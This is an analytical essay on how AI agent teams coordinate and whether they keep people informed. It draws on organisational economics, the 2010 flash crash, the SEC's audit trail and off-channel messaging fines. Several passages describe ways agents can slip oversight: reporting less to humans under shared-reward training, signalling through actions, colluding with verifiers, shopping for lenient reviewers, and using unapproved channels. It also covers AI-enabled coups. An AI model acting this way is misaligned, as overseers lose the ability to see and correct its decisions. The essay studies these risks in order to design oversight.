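| Arrangement | Net gain before agents (*c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3) | Net gain with agents (*c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.01) | Net gain with agents and cheap reading (*c* = 0.01, *d* = 0.01) | Director learns both needs |
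|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Through the director | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.627 | Yes |
| Direct | 0.067 | 0.647 | 0.647 | No |
| Direct, with copies | −0.133 | 0.447 | 0.627 | Yes |

Suppose an informed director is worth *b* to the company each month, because the director sometimes stops an order that shouldn't go out. With agents, the company gets 0.647 without copies and 0.447 + *b* with them, so it should want copies if *b* is more than 0.2. It has no reason to go back to the old route, which would give it only 0.267 + *b*.

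But the payoff the agents are trying to maximise doesn't include *b*. Sending copies lowers that payoff by 0.2 however valuable the director's knowledge is, so a team that chose its information structure by that payoff alone would never send them. The office staff had the same incentives and kept the director informed only because the easiest way to coordinate happened to go through the director's office.

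The company might still be better off than before the agents arrived. Leaving out *b*, its net gain has risen by 0.38, from 0.267 to 0.647. If *b* is 0.3, the savings outweigh the loss of oversight, though the company could gain another 0.1 by requiring copies. If *b* is 0.5, the company is worse off than before.

The organisations that Zarov and colleagues built may be a parallel, because every agent trained on the same collective reward, much like a team in Marschak's sense. As training went on, the agents used more computing power to communicate with each other, but they reported less to people in two of the three scenarios that tested this. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause.

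### If reading gets cheaper too

Suppose the director has an AI summariser good enough to cut the cost of each message from 0.1 to 0.01, leaving aside whether machine readers are that reliable. Direct exchange still gives the team 0.647, while going through the director and direct exchange with copies to the director both give 0.627.

The team still has an incentive to leave the director out, but it has shrunk from 0.38 to 0.02. The team would choose the director's route without being told to only if *c* fell below 0.005, which is half of *d*. But the company can tell the agents to send copies, and the instruction now uses up 3% of the gain from sharing instead of 30%. Copies are worth having once *b* exceeds 0.02. In this version of the example, the director stays uninformed only if nobody gives the instruction or the agents don't follow it.

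### Conflicting goals, wrong beliefs and limited attention

The example assumes that the agents tell the truth because they share a goal. If the company scored the London agent only on London's supply, that agent could claim to need 40 extra laptops instead of 20 and get the Leeds agent to order 13 fewer than usual. A director who read a copy of the message would then see the false figure.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) studied how the head of an organisation can get self-interested managers to behave like a team. Each manager knows the circumstances of one division, and the head makes a decision that affects all of them, so a manager may gain by lying. Giving everyone a share of the total profit removes the conflict, but it doesn't distinguish managers who perform well from those who don't. Groves found pay rules under which managers do best by reporting accurately and deciding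 well, even though the head can't verify the reports. But managers in his model communicate only with the head, so the result doesn't cover managers who can agree on their reports beforehand, as agents with direct channels could.

The theory also assumes that team members share the same beliefs about how likely each event is. Varaiya calls this assumption "crucial" and notes that the theory can't handle members with different expectations. But shared beliefs can be wrong. Suppose both agents believe that *q* is 0.5 when the offices don't interfere with each other. Agents that share information then have an expected payoff of 0.889, while agents that never communicate still get 2, because those that share use accurate messages to correct for a problem that doesn't exist. In this example, sharing does harm whenever the true *q* is below about 0.31. Two agents built on the same model could easily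 have the same wrong belief, and talking to each other wouldn't reveal it. The director couldn't detect it from copies of their messages without also comparing the orders with their results.

In the example, each message also places the same burden on the director, however many arrive. But the director's hours are limited, like those of the managers in Radner's 1993 model. If two agents exchanged information once a second and reading both copies took a minute, the director could read only one exchange in 60, and the company couldn't raise that share by paying the director more.

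### When actions carry the information

Agents can inform each other without sending messages. Suppose the London agent orders first and the Leeds agent, seeing the order in the purchasing system, cuts its order by half of the amount London ordered above the usual number. Knowing this, the London agent does best to order a third more than its office's extra need. The expected payoff is 2.333, which is half the gain from full sharing. The agents at Thoughtworks coordinated in a similar way. A director who saw London's order and knew the rule could still work out London's need.

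Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, showed that such signals can take a form that is hard to anticipate. In his problem, a number starts at random, typically about 10 above or below zero. The first controller sees it exactly and can move it, at a cost of 0.01 times the square of the distance. The second controller sees the new number with a random error of about 1 and has to estimate it, at a cost equal to the square of the mistake. (Witsenhausen treats the problem in general, and these values are one case.)

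The best straight-line rules here have an average cost of 0.99. Witsenhausen had the first controller move every positive number to 10 and every negative number to −10. The second controller then only has to tell 10 from −10, which an error of 1 almost never prevents, and the average cost falls to about 0.40. This disproved some engineers' conjecture that straight-line rules were always best for problems of this kind. Rules that move the numbers to more than two points can lower the cost further. Witsenhausen proved that a best rule exists but did not find it.

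When the first controller in Witsenhausen's problem moves a 7 to a 10, it makes a small correction and also sends a signal. An observer who didn't know the convention would probably notice only the correction. The controllers use this code because it helps them do their job, not to hide anything, so an overseer can't assume that only agents with something to conceal will communicate through their actions. Witsenhausen recommended treating communication links as part of the system under control, and the choice of what to communicate as part of the policy for controlling it. An overseer who followed that advice would examine an agent's choices about whom to tell along with its other decisions.

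Ho and Chu (1972) showed in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* that this difficulty disappears if, whenever one member's action affects what a later member sees, the later member also knows everything the earlier one knew. Members then have nothing left to signal through their actions, and straight-line rules are best again, given the same kind of payoff and uncertainty as in Radner's theorem. A chain of command, one of their examples, meets this condition without any sideways communication.

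Under this condition, a later member can also work out exactly what the earlier members did, because the team agreed on its rules in advance. An overseer who knew the rules and had all of each agent's information could do the same and notice any action that broke the rules. But Ho and Chu point out that this deduction fails if members choose partly at random. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so two agents with identical information can act differently. An overseer therefore needs a record of what each agent did as well as the information it had.

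## What does a human check add besides passing information along?

In the example with two offices, an informed finance director was valuable because the director sometimes stopped an order that shouldn't go out. To do that, the director has to know about the order before the supplier ships, judge it well, and have the right to refuse it. A required sign-off also means that two employees who want to cheat the company have to get past a third person, who may refuse to go along or tell someone outside. If agents settle orders in direct messages and software logs every message, the company keeps the information but may lose the other safeguards.

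### A second opinion

People sometimes turn down good projects and approve bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation arranges its decision makers affects which of these mistakes it makes. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they called a polyarchy, several people can each approve projects on their own.

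Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If two such reviewers make independent mistakes and both must approve, 81% of good proposals (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3) pass. If one approval is enough, a proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it.

| Arrangement | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve, independent mistakes | 81% | 9% |
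| Either can approve, independent mistakes | 99% | 51% |
| Both must approve, but one copies the other's verdict half the time | 85.5% | 19.5% |
| Two reviewers with identical mistakes, under either rule | 90% | 30% |

The better rule depends on how much harm a bad proposal does. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are good and 100 are bad. Requiring a second, independent approval loses 81 good proposals and stops 21 bad ones, so it pays if a bad proposal costs the company more than about four times what a good one earns. The second reviewer also has to check the 840 proposals that the first one passed, which takes 42 hours at three minutes each. If either reviewer can approve, the second checks only the 160 that the first rejected, which takes eight hours.

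Two copies of one model may make identical mistakes, in which case the second copy adds nothing and 30% of bad proposals still pass. A person can catch some of these even if they are a worse judge than the model. Suppose the person passes only 80% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones, both worse than the model's rates, but makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. Adding this person lowers the share of bad proposals that pass from 30% to 15%, but also lowers the share of good ones from 90% to 72%. Among the same 1,000 proposals, the company loses 162 good ones to stop 15 bad ones, so the person is worth adding only where passing a bad proposal does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

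The benefit of a human check comes from the person making different mistakes than the first model, so a model from another developer might do as well. A person who reads only the first model's summary is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Cheap messages can also make a strict review process lenient. If one reviewer rejects an agent's proposal, the agent can spend about half a cent to ask another. If it can try ten reviewers who make mistakes independently and needs only one approval, 97% of bad proposals eventually pass. To prevent this, the software has to record the first refusal and make it binding.

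### Authority on paper and in practice

A director who approves every proposal screens out none of the bad ones. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show why this can be a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know enough to judge them. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior succeeds, they pick the project they like best. If only the subordinate succeeds, they recommend their own favourite, which may not be the best one for the superior. The superior approves it because it is usually better than doing nothing, and some of the other projects are so bad that choosing one at random would be too risky.

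Suppose 95% of the orders that agents propose would gain the company $1,000 each and the other 5% would lose it $10,000 each. If the director can't tell them apart, the company gains an average of $450 per order when the director approves them all and nothing when the director refuses them all. Refusing only the bad ones would raise the average to $950. A three-minute check costs $3 if the director's time costs $60 an hour, so checking is worthwhile. But if 2,000 orders arrive every hour, the director can check only 20 of them and does best to approve the other 1,980 unread. The agents then have real authority over 99% of the orders, although the director has formal authority over all of them.

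One advantage of a busy superior is that subordinates put more effort into finding good projects, because they expect to be overruled less often. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a firm does best when its superiors have somewhat more subordinates than they can supervise well. This argument may be weaker for AI agents, whose effort depends on their training and on how much computing their operator pays for.

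Formal authority can be useful even to a superior who knows very little. If some projects would do harm, and the subordinate can prove that a proposal isn't one of them, the superior can withhold approval until they see the proof. The finance director can insist on seeing the supplier's written delivery guarantee without knowing anything about laptops. But the director has to be able to verify the evidence, so an agent's own assurance wouldn't be enough.

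A signature also identifies someone to hold responsible. Aghion and Tirole cite legal scholars who think that liability should take account of real authority, so that a director or parent company involved in only a few activities would bear more liability than one involved in many. By that reasoning, adding one person's name to the decisions of 10,000 agents does little to make anyone accountable for them.

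### Agreements between subordinates

A superior who has too little time to check work can appoint somebody else to do it, but that person might side with the people they are checking. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a firm with a worker, a supervisor and a head. The supervisor samples the worker's output and reports how many parts are faulty. If the supervisor and worker can't make private deals, the head can get an honest report by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie.

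Now suppose the worker loses $10 for each faulty part in the report, and the sample contains eight. The worker can offer the supervisor a favour worth $40 to report none, which leaves each of them $40 better off. In the extreme case, where the head sees only that the parts arrived, the supervisor's reports become worthless and the head would do better without a supervisor. If the head can see some sign of true quality, such as later customer complaints, the supervisor's pay can depend on it and the reports regain some value.

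As evidence that such coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and it was hard to get information from them. The favours are mostly non-monetary. Long relationships make these deals easier to enforce, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move inspectors around.

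A similar problem could arise between an agent and the verifier that checks its work. If a developer trains both on whether the team's output is approved, both score better when the verifier lets through faults that nobody else will catch. They may not need to exchange any messages about it. Scoring the verifier separately, on the faults it finds, would remove that shared incentive.

Contact between subordinates can also help the person in charge. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, studied when a superior should allow it, and Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, explained their result. Suppose two salespeople can see how hard the other works, but their manager can't. If they can make agreements, each can hold the other to a promise to work hard. The manager then gets the same effort while making their pay depend less on luck. But they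 have a reason to make such agreements only if the manager pays each partly for the other's results.

An agreement between two salespeople prevents their manager from judging them against each other, which works better than judging each alone when luck affects both in the same way. Suppose each one's monthly sales have a variance of 10, and 9 of that comes from the local economy they share. The difference between their sales then has a variance of only 2, so the manager can learn much more from it about who worked harder. But if the two agree to work less, both sell less and the difference stays the same. Agreements therefore help the manager when the two results are weakly correlated and do harm above some level of correlation.

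An overseer can check an answer by giving several agents the same problem and comparing their answers. If the agents can talk first, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The overseer could stop them from communicating until each has answered, then let them cooperate.

Itoh adds that side agreements have no value to the superior if the subordinates can observe only what the superior also observes. An overseer who could follow a complete log would see nearly everything the agents see. The agents' messages would still help them coordinate their orders, but the overseer would no longer need the agents to check each other's conduct.

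### Time to object

Meetings and reports take time, and someone can object while they are under way. In the original laptop example, two days pass between the managers' agreement and the order. Suppose there is a 5% chance each working hour that somebody notices a bad order's flaw. Over two eight-hour days, the chance that somebody notices is 56%. If agents place the order two seconds after agreeing, it is about 0.003%. The company never designed the two-day gap as a safeguard, so it might not think to replace it.

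Urgency also makes people check less carefully. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, a product will soon be obsolete, so the superior loses profit while checking it. The shorter the product's life, the sooner the superior stops checking and approves it, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough doesn't check at all. A subordinate whose project the superior would dislike therefore has a reason to submit it late, although a superior who realises this may check late proposals more carefully.

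A company could instead let its agents act first and have the director reverse their mistakes later. But when reversing a mistake would cost more than it saves, the director will let it stand. Suppose an agent buys 200 laptops, and returning them would cost $9,000. A director who learns afterwards that another supplier was $6,000 cheaper will keep the laptops, but could have saved the $6,000 by checking the order first. Some actions, such as publishing a confidential file, can't be undone at all.

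Software can restore the delay, for instance by holding every order above $100,000 for two working days. The hold is useful only if somebody looks at the order during that time. If a monitor can examine each order within a minute and reliably find the bad ones, a much shorter hold would be enough.

### People who can refuse or speak out

Anyone who wants to misuse an organisation usually needs help from people inside it, and those people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whom leaders have needed to carry out their orders, and those systems might be loyal to one person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process that requires no plot. Companies and governments serve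 people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and support, so they may serve those interests less well as AI takes over that work.

Suppose a scheme needs 50 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or telling an outsider. The chance that at least one of them will is 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and the scheme needs only three people, that chance falls to 6%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which overstates how much protection a large group gives. Fear can silence everyone at once, and many of history's worst abuses had thousands of participants.

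Adding agents doesn't necessarily restore the protection. If 10,000 copies of a model all respond to an order in the same way, they offer only one chance of refusal. But a developer could train the model to refuse such orders much more reliably than people do, in which case every copy would refuse. The protection then depends on how the developer trains the model and whether anyone can tamper with that training.

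The same applies to ordinary wrongdoing in a company. Aghion and Tirole suggest that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out policies they find offensive, such as covering up a scandal or polluting a river. An employee who overhears such a plan in a meeting can object even if nobody asked for their approval. When agents make the arrangements among themselves, fewer employees can overhear the plan.

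### Where human checks fall short

These protections are often weaker in practice than on an organisation chart, because reports lose information as they move up. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of economic models, describes experiments in which people pass a message along a chain. Information disappears even though each person is satisfied that they have passed on everything important. If every hand-off preserved 90% of the content, 59% would remain after five. An overseer who can read the original messages avoids those losses.

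People also hold information back. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share background knowledge that would help the superior investigate, but a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule the subordinate. If the subordinate has a 90% chance of identifying their favourite project, and the superior's choice would be worth only 60% as much to them, the subordinate does better to keep quiet. The superior may therefore hear more by giving the subordinate the final say than by requiring approval. The opposite can happen when the two want similar things.

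A complete log makes it harder to hold things back, but close observation can also have drawbacks. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes information about the consequences of an expert's action from information about the action itself. An expert who wants to look competent may, when watched, do what people expect a competent expert to do, even when private evidence favors a different action.

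Suppose an established supplier is better than a newcomer in 80% of cases. Half of purchasing experts are able and always identify the better supplier, while the other half are right 85% of the time. If everyone follows their evidence, able experts recommend the established supplier 80% of the time and weaker ones 71% of the time. A manager who sees only the recommendation will see a 53% chance that the expert is able if it favours the established supplier and a 41% chance if it favours the newcomer. Experts who worry about their reputation will then recommend the established supplier whatever they have found. If they all do, they are right 80% of the time instead of 92.5%, and the manager can no longer tell which of them are able.

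An AI agent has no career, but rewarding it for steps that look sensible in its trace might produce similar behaviour. Scoring agents on their results, and using traces to investigate failures, should reduce that risk. Overseers would still need traces, since they may find out about a problem too late if they wait for results.

### What a complete log could replace

A complete log that people can understand would be a good substitute for reports that only pass on facts, but the other functions of a human check need more than a log.

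| Function | What a complete log contributes | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening proposals | The evidence behind each one | A reviewer that makes different mistakes and can block a proposal |
| Exercising authority | What the agents knew and planned | Someone with the time to understand it and the power to stop it |
| Preventing private deals | Any messages in which agents arrange them | Checkers whose rewards don't depend on the team's success |
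| Allowing time to object | Nothing, if the action follows immediately | A hold before actions that are hard to reverse |
| Refusing to take part | Nothing | People or agents that are able and willing to refuse |
| Disclosing wrongdoing | Evidence that is better than memory | A reader whom the wrongdoer doesn't control |

AI could do much of this work. A monitor can screen orders and place a hold, and a well-trained agent can refuse an instruction. Disclosure is harder to automate, because somebody decides who may open the log and where its alerts go. If that person is the finance director, the log could contain proof of the director's own fraud without anyone else seeing it.

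## What happened in finance when trading and staff messages moved to faster channels?

Financial firms went through two comparable changes before anyone ran networks of AI agents. Computer programs took over most trading from people, and staff moved some business conversations from recorded office systems to apps on their own phones. US regulators investigated what went wrong in both cases. The trading case is evidence on whether people can follow fast exchanges between machines when good records exist. The messaging case is evidence on whether decisions move off a recorded channel when an easier one is available.

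### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with a single large sale.

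A mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In a similar sale within the previous 12 months, people had entered some of the orders by hand, and the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

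The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. By 2:41 pm in New York, nine minutes after the sale began, they had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold, and they started to sell them. In the next few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, and the price fell by 3%.

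The fund's program responded to this volume by selling faster. Suppose investors trade 1,000 contracts with each other in one minute, so the program sells 90 in the next. If fast traders also resell contracts among themselves 9,000 times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900, even though investors don't want to buy any more than before. The program's designers had treated volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but for a few minutes higher volume did not mean the market could absorb more.

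The clearest evidence comes from the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, when fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% during those seconds. The joint report compares the trading to a game of hot potato.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report* (2010) credits stop logic, a feature that briefly pauses the market when there are too few orders to trade against. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, so the pause worked mainly by interrupting the trading programs.

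Individual shares fared worse for a few minutes. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few buyers were left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse.

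### Halts as a remedy

Exchanges had adopted rules for halting the whole market after the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 wasn't large enough to trigger them. CME Group urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits in every market. From June 2010, exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with price bands, which for most large companies prevent trades at prices more than 5% above or below the recent average during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

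Halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading in shares and funds more than 1,200 times, which made the funds harder to value because a fund's value depends on the prices of the shares it holds. Halts also suit trading unusually well. A five-second pause in trading doesn't change the contract being traded, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them in a worse state than before. Limits on the speed or number of agents involve similar trade-offs.

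### How long the explanation took

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings on 18 May 2010, 12 days after the crash, and their final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. They had plenty of data. Euromoney quotes the SEC as saying it analysed the price, time and volume of over 19 billion shares traded on the day of the crash, and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange for every millisecond. The preliminary report ran to 151 pages, but Euromoney called it "not very illuminating" because it offered six working hypotheses and no clear cause.

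The final report gave the large sale a central role in the crash. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the E-mini market, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on previous days. Over the three days before the crash, 15 high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume in a market of nearly 12,000 traders. The report and the paper could both be right, since trading that does no harm on an ordinary day may speed up a fall when someone is selling $4.1 billion of contracts.

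In 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his family's home in west London, with contributing to the 2010 flash crash. It alleged that he had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. Economists have disputed how much difference his orders made.

Part of the difficulty was that outside analysts had the orders but not the programs that produced them. An order record contains a price, a quantity and a time, but not the rule that led a program to sell. Without that rule, and with several programs reacting to each other at once, analysts could easily mistake correlation for cause. An AI agent's trace should be easier to interpret because it includes the agent's written reasoning, if that reasoning reflects what drove the decision.

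The crash therefore supports the part of the worry about timing and understanding. It is weaker evidence about teams, because trading firms compete and their programs reacted to prices and volume without exchanging messages or sharing a goal. The programs also did not take decisions away from a channel that people had been reading. The fund's staff gave up the chance to slow the sale when they chose a program that ignored the price.

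### A complete record of US trading

On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of trading across all US stock and options markets. Regulators already had several separate records, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining them as cumbersome, slow and prone to error, partly because records from different systems often had no common field for matching them. The oldest system in use covers only completed trades, so investigators can't use it alone to detect spoofing, which depends on orders that the trader cancels.

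The audit trail records every stage of each order. Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker sends an order for 600 to one exchange and an order for 400 to another, then cancels the second order before anyone fills it. The broker and the exchanges each report the events they handled, with their own identifiers. The system links those identifiers and assigns one number to the whole sequence, so an investigator can see the cancelled order as well as the completed trade.

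The consolidated audit trail took just over 14 years to build. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building it at more than $500 million.

| | 2016 plan | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records or events a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
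| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (original 2025 budget) |
| Cost per million | $3.80 | $1.60 |

The last row is a rough calculation that divides the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume. It suggests that recording each event cost less than half what the SEC had expected. The total bill still more than quadrupled because the number of events rose tenfold. Operators of agent networks could also see their total recording costs rise, since agents may communicate more when messages are cheaper.

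Funding the record has caused as much trouble as building it. Exchanges and brokers bear the cost while regulators get most of the benefit, much as the two ordering agents would pay for copies that only the finance director needed. A federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in 2025. The *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) of CAT LLC, the company that runs the system, therefore included no income and projected that the company's reserves would run out in the third quarter of 2026. The SEC approved a new funding model in March 2026, and opponents challenged that in court too.

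The SEC has made the record less complete and slower to use to save money. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the SEC let the operators delete data more than three years old and relaxed their processing deadlines. The SEC expected these and related changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The 2026 budget was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

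Privacy concerns have further reduced what the Consolidated Audit Trail collects, and it no longer includes customers' names, addresses or years of birth. Investigators can still follow one customer's orders across brokers using a coded identifier, but they have to ask the brokers separately who the customer is. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, who called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A complete log of a company's agents would also attract thieves, because it would bring together everything the agents had read.

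On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

Even this record has gaps that would matter in another crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, so the E-mini sale that began the 2010 crash would fall outside it. The order of events can also be uncertain. Under the November proposal, most of the clocks that firms use to record trading would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' clocks could differ by as much as 100 milliseconds. During the worst 14 seconds of the 2010 crash, fast traders traded an average of about 190 contracts every 100 milliseconds. An investigator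 who relied only on two firms' timestamps might not be able to tell which had reacted to the other.

A company that runs all its agents on its own systems would avoid many of these problems, because it can choose one format and one clock and doesn't need 29 exchanges and associations to agree on who pays. The problems are more likely to return when agents from different companies deal with each other and each company keeps its own log.

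### Business on personal phones

US brokers and investment advisers must keep many of their business messages and produce them when the SEC asks. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* quotes the SEC calling these records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities laws. Firms provided email and other systems that kept copies, but many staff also discussed business on their own phones through iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal, and the firms kept no copies of those messages.

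The SEC began to pursue this in 2021, starting with the largest Wall Street firms and moving on to smaller advisers.

| Period | Firms or cases | SEC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to August 2023 | 30 | $1.5 billion |
| September 2023 | 10 | $79 million |
| 2024 | More than 70 | More than $500 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63 million |

The first total comes from PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges Wells, BNP, Others With Electronic Communications Misuse*, the second from ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Drops New Wave of WhatsApp Fines on BDs, Advisory Firms* (2023), the third from Briz, Magee and Kernisky's *A Long Winter's Nap* (2024), and the fourth from Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*. Together they come to roughly 120 firms and at least $2.1 billion in fines. The CFTC also imposed fines, which came to $260 million in August 2023 alone, based on totals Legal Dive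 reported.

The exact contents of the missing messages are unknown, but the records investment advisers had to keep included messages about recommendations and advice to clients. Mondaq's *WhatsApp All Over Again* reports that, in the SEC's view, some firms had probably deprived it of messages it needed in other investigations. The people responsible for enforcing the rules often broke them. Managing directors and other supervisors messaged junior staff they were supposed to oversee, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024).

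### Why staff switched

Staff could still use the recorded channels, so they must have had some reason to prefer the others. The penalties show that they broke the rules but not why. Convenience is a plausible motive. Suppose a broker gets 30 WhatsApp messages a day from clients, and each takes ten seconds to answer there but a minute to answer by recorded email. Using the app saves the broker 25 minutes a day. A record mainly benefits investors and regulators, and any fine falls on the firm, perhaps years later.

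Some staff may also have used these channels to conceal what they were doing. Signal lets users set messages to delete themselves, and someone planning to mislead a client would have good reason to avoid the company's archive. But the SEC described messaging outside the archive at 11 firms as "pervasive and longstanding", going back to at least 2019, and supervisors openly took part with their own staff. That fits a shared habit better than many separate plots, though such a habit also makes it easier for someone with something to hide to go unnoticed.

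Some messages went unrecorded without anyone intending to evade recording. IQ-EQ's *Roundup* describes a firm that allowed texting only on approved phones and archived those messages. Its phone provider mistakenly switched on texting on about 1,700 other phones, and some 330,000 messages never reached the archive. The firm hadn't tested whether its controls worked.

This case supports the claim that people can move decisions off a recorded channel when an easier one appears, even where the law requires the record and the penalties are large. It also shows that an overseer may not notice the move from the record itself. A firm's email archive contains no sign of messages sent on another system, so it can look complete while the important conversations happen elsewhere. Investigators had to look at personal phones to find the missing messages.

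Enforcement did change some firms' behaviour. The SEC required many of them to hire independent compliance consultants and reduced the penalties of firms that reported themselves. Global Relay quotes Sanjay Wadhwa, a senior SEC enforcement official, as saying that firms were improving their policies and procedures. Both had an interest in reporting progress, since Wadhwa helped run the programme and Global Relay sells message-archiving software. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested that the change of administration might make the January 2025 cases the last of the sweep. If so, firms would have less reason to keep checking, even though the apps would still be just as convenient.

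A company has more control over its AI agents than a bank has over its staff, because agents don't have personal phones and the company can block any connection it hasn't approved. But agents can also pass information through shared files and systems that nobody set up as channels, as the OpenAI agents that METR investigated did. To know whether its message log is complete, a company would have to search those places too, much as the SEC had to look beyond the banks' email archives.

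## How do teams of AI agents coordinate, and do they still report to people?

Bank staff left recorded channels because others were more convenient. AI agents also choose among channels, and researchers can observe those choices closely because they build the agents' environment and can log nearly everything in it. Two projects provide most of the evidence.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) analysed 1,902 runs in which teams of up to 16 agents wrote small programs. All the agents used the same version of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, each agent held part of a specification that the team had to piece together. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain, and agents with adjacent steps had to agree on how they would fit together.

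Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a model for teamwork. It has 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves, which makes it much smaller than the leading models. The chief agent and its specialists all ran on the same model. They practised in 147 environments, on tasks including rebuilding software, researching companies and betting on sport. Over 200 steps of training on a shared reward, the model became more likely to repeat what its higher-scoring teams had done.

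The training favoured teams by design. A deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave an advantage to agents that worked in parallel, and chiefs lost points if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. The experiment therefore shows how agents organise themselves when they have to form teams, but not whether they would choose to form them.

### What coordination costs an agent

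Writing a message takes an agent little effort, but the recipient has to read it and work out what to do about it. In the teams that Zarov and colleagues trained, coordination took 12% of the agents' working time when the chief could hire one specialist and 30% when it could hire eight. Coordination time includes hiring, messages, posts, shared documents and reading each other's traces, but not waiting. A team of nine that spends 29% of its time on coordination has the equivalent of just over six agents left for the task.

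The researchers compared these figures with two simple models, both of which assume that a link between two agents takes up a share *c* of each one's time. In the first model, all *n* agents in a team deal with each other, so each has *n* − 1 links and spends *c*(*n* − 1) of its time on them. In the second, the agents form a reporting tree, which has only *n* − 1 links in total. Each link involves two agents, so the average agent spends 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n* of its time on links. When a team grows from two agents to nine, the average share of an agent's time spent on links rises by a factor of 8 in the first model and about 1.8 in the second. The measured share rose by a factor of 2.4.

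| Agents, including the chief | Measured share of time | Best-fitting reporting tree | Best-fitting all-pairs contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 38% |

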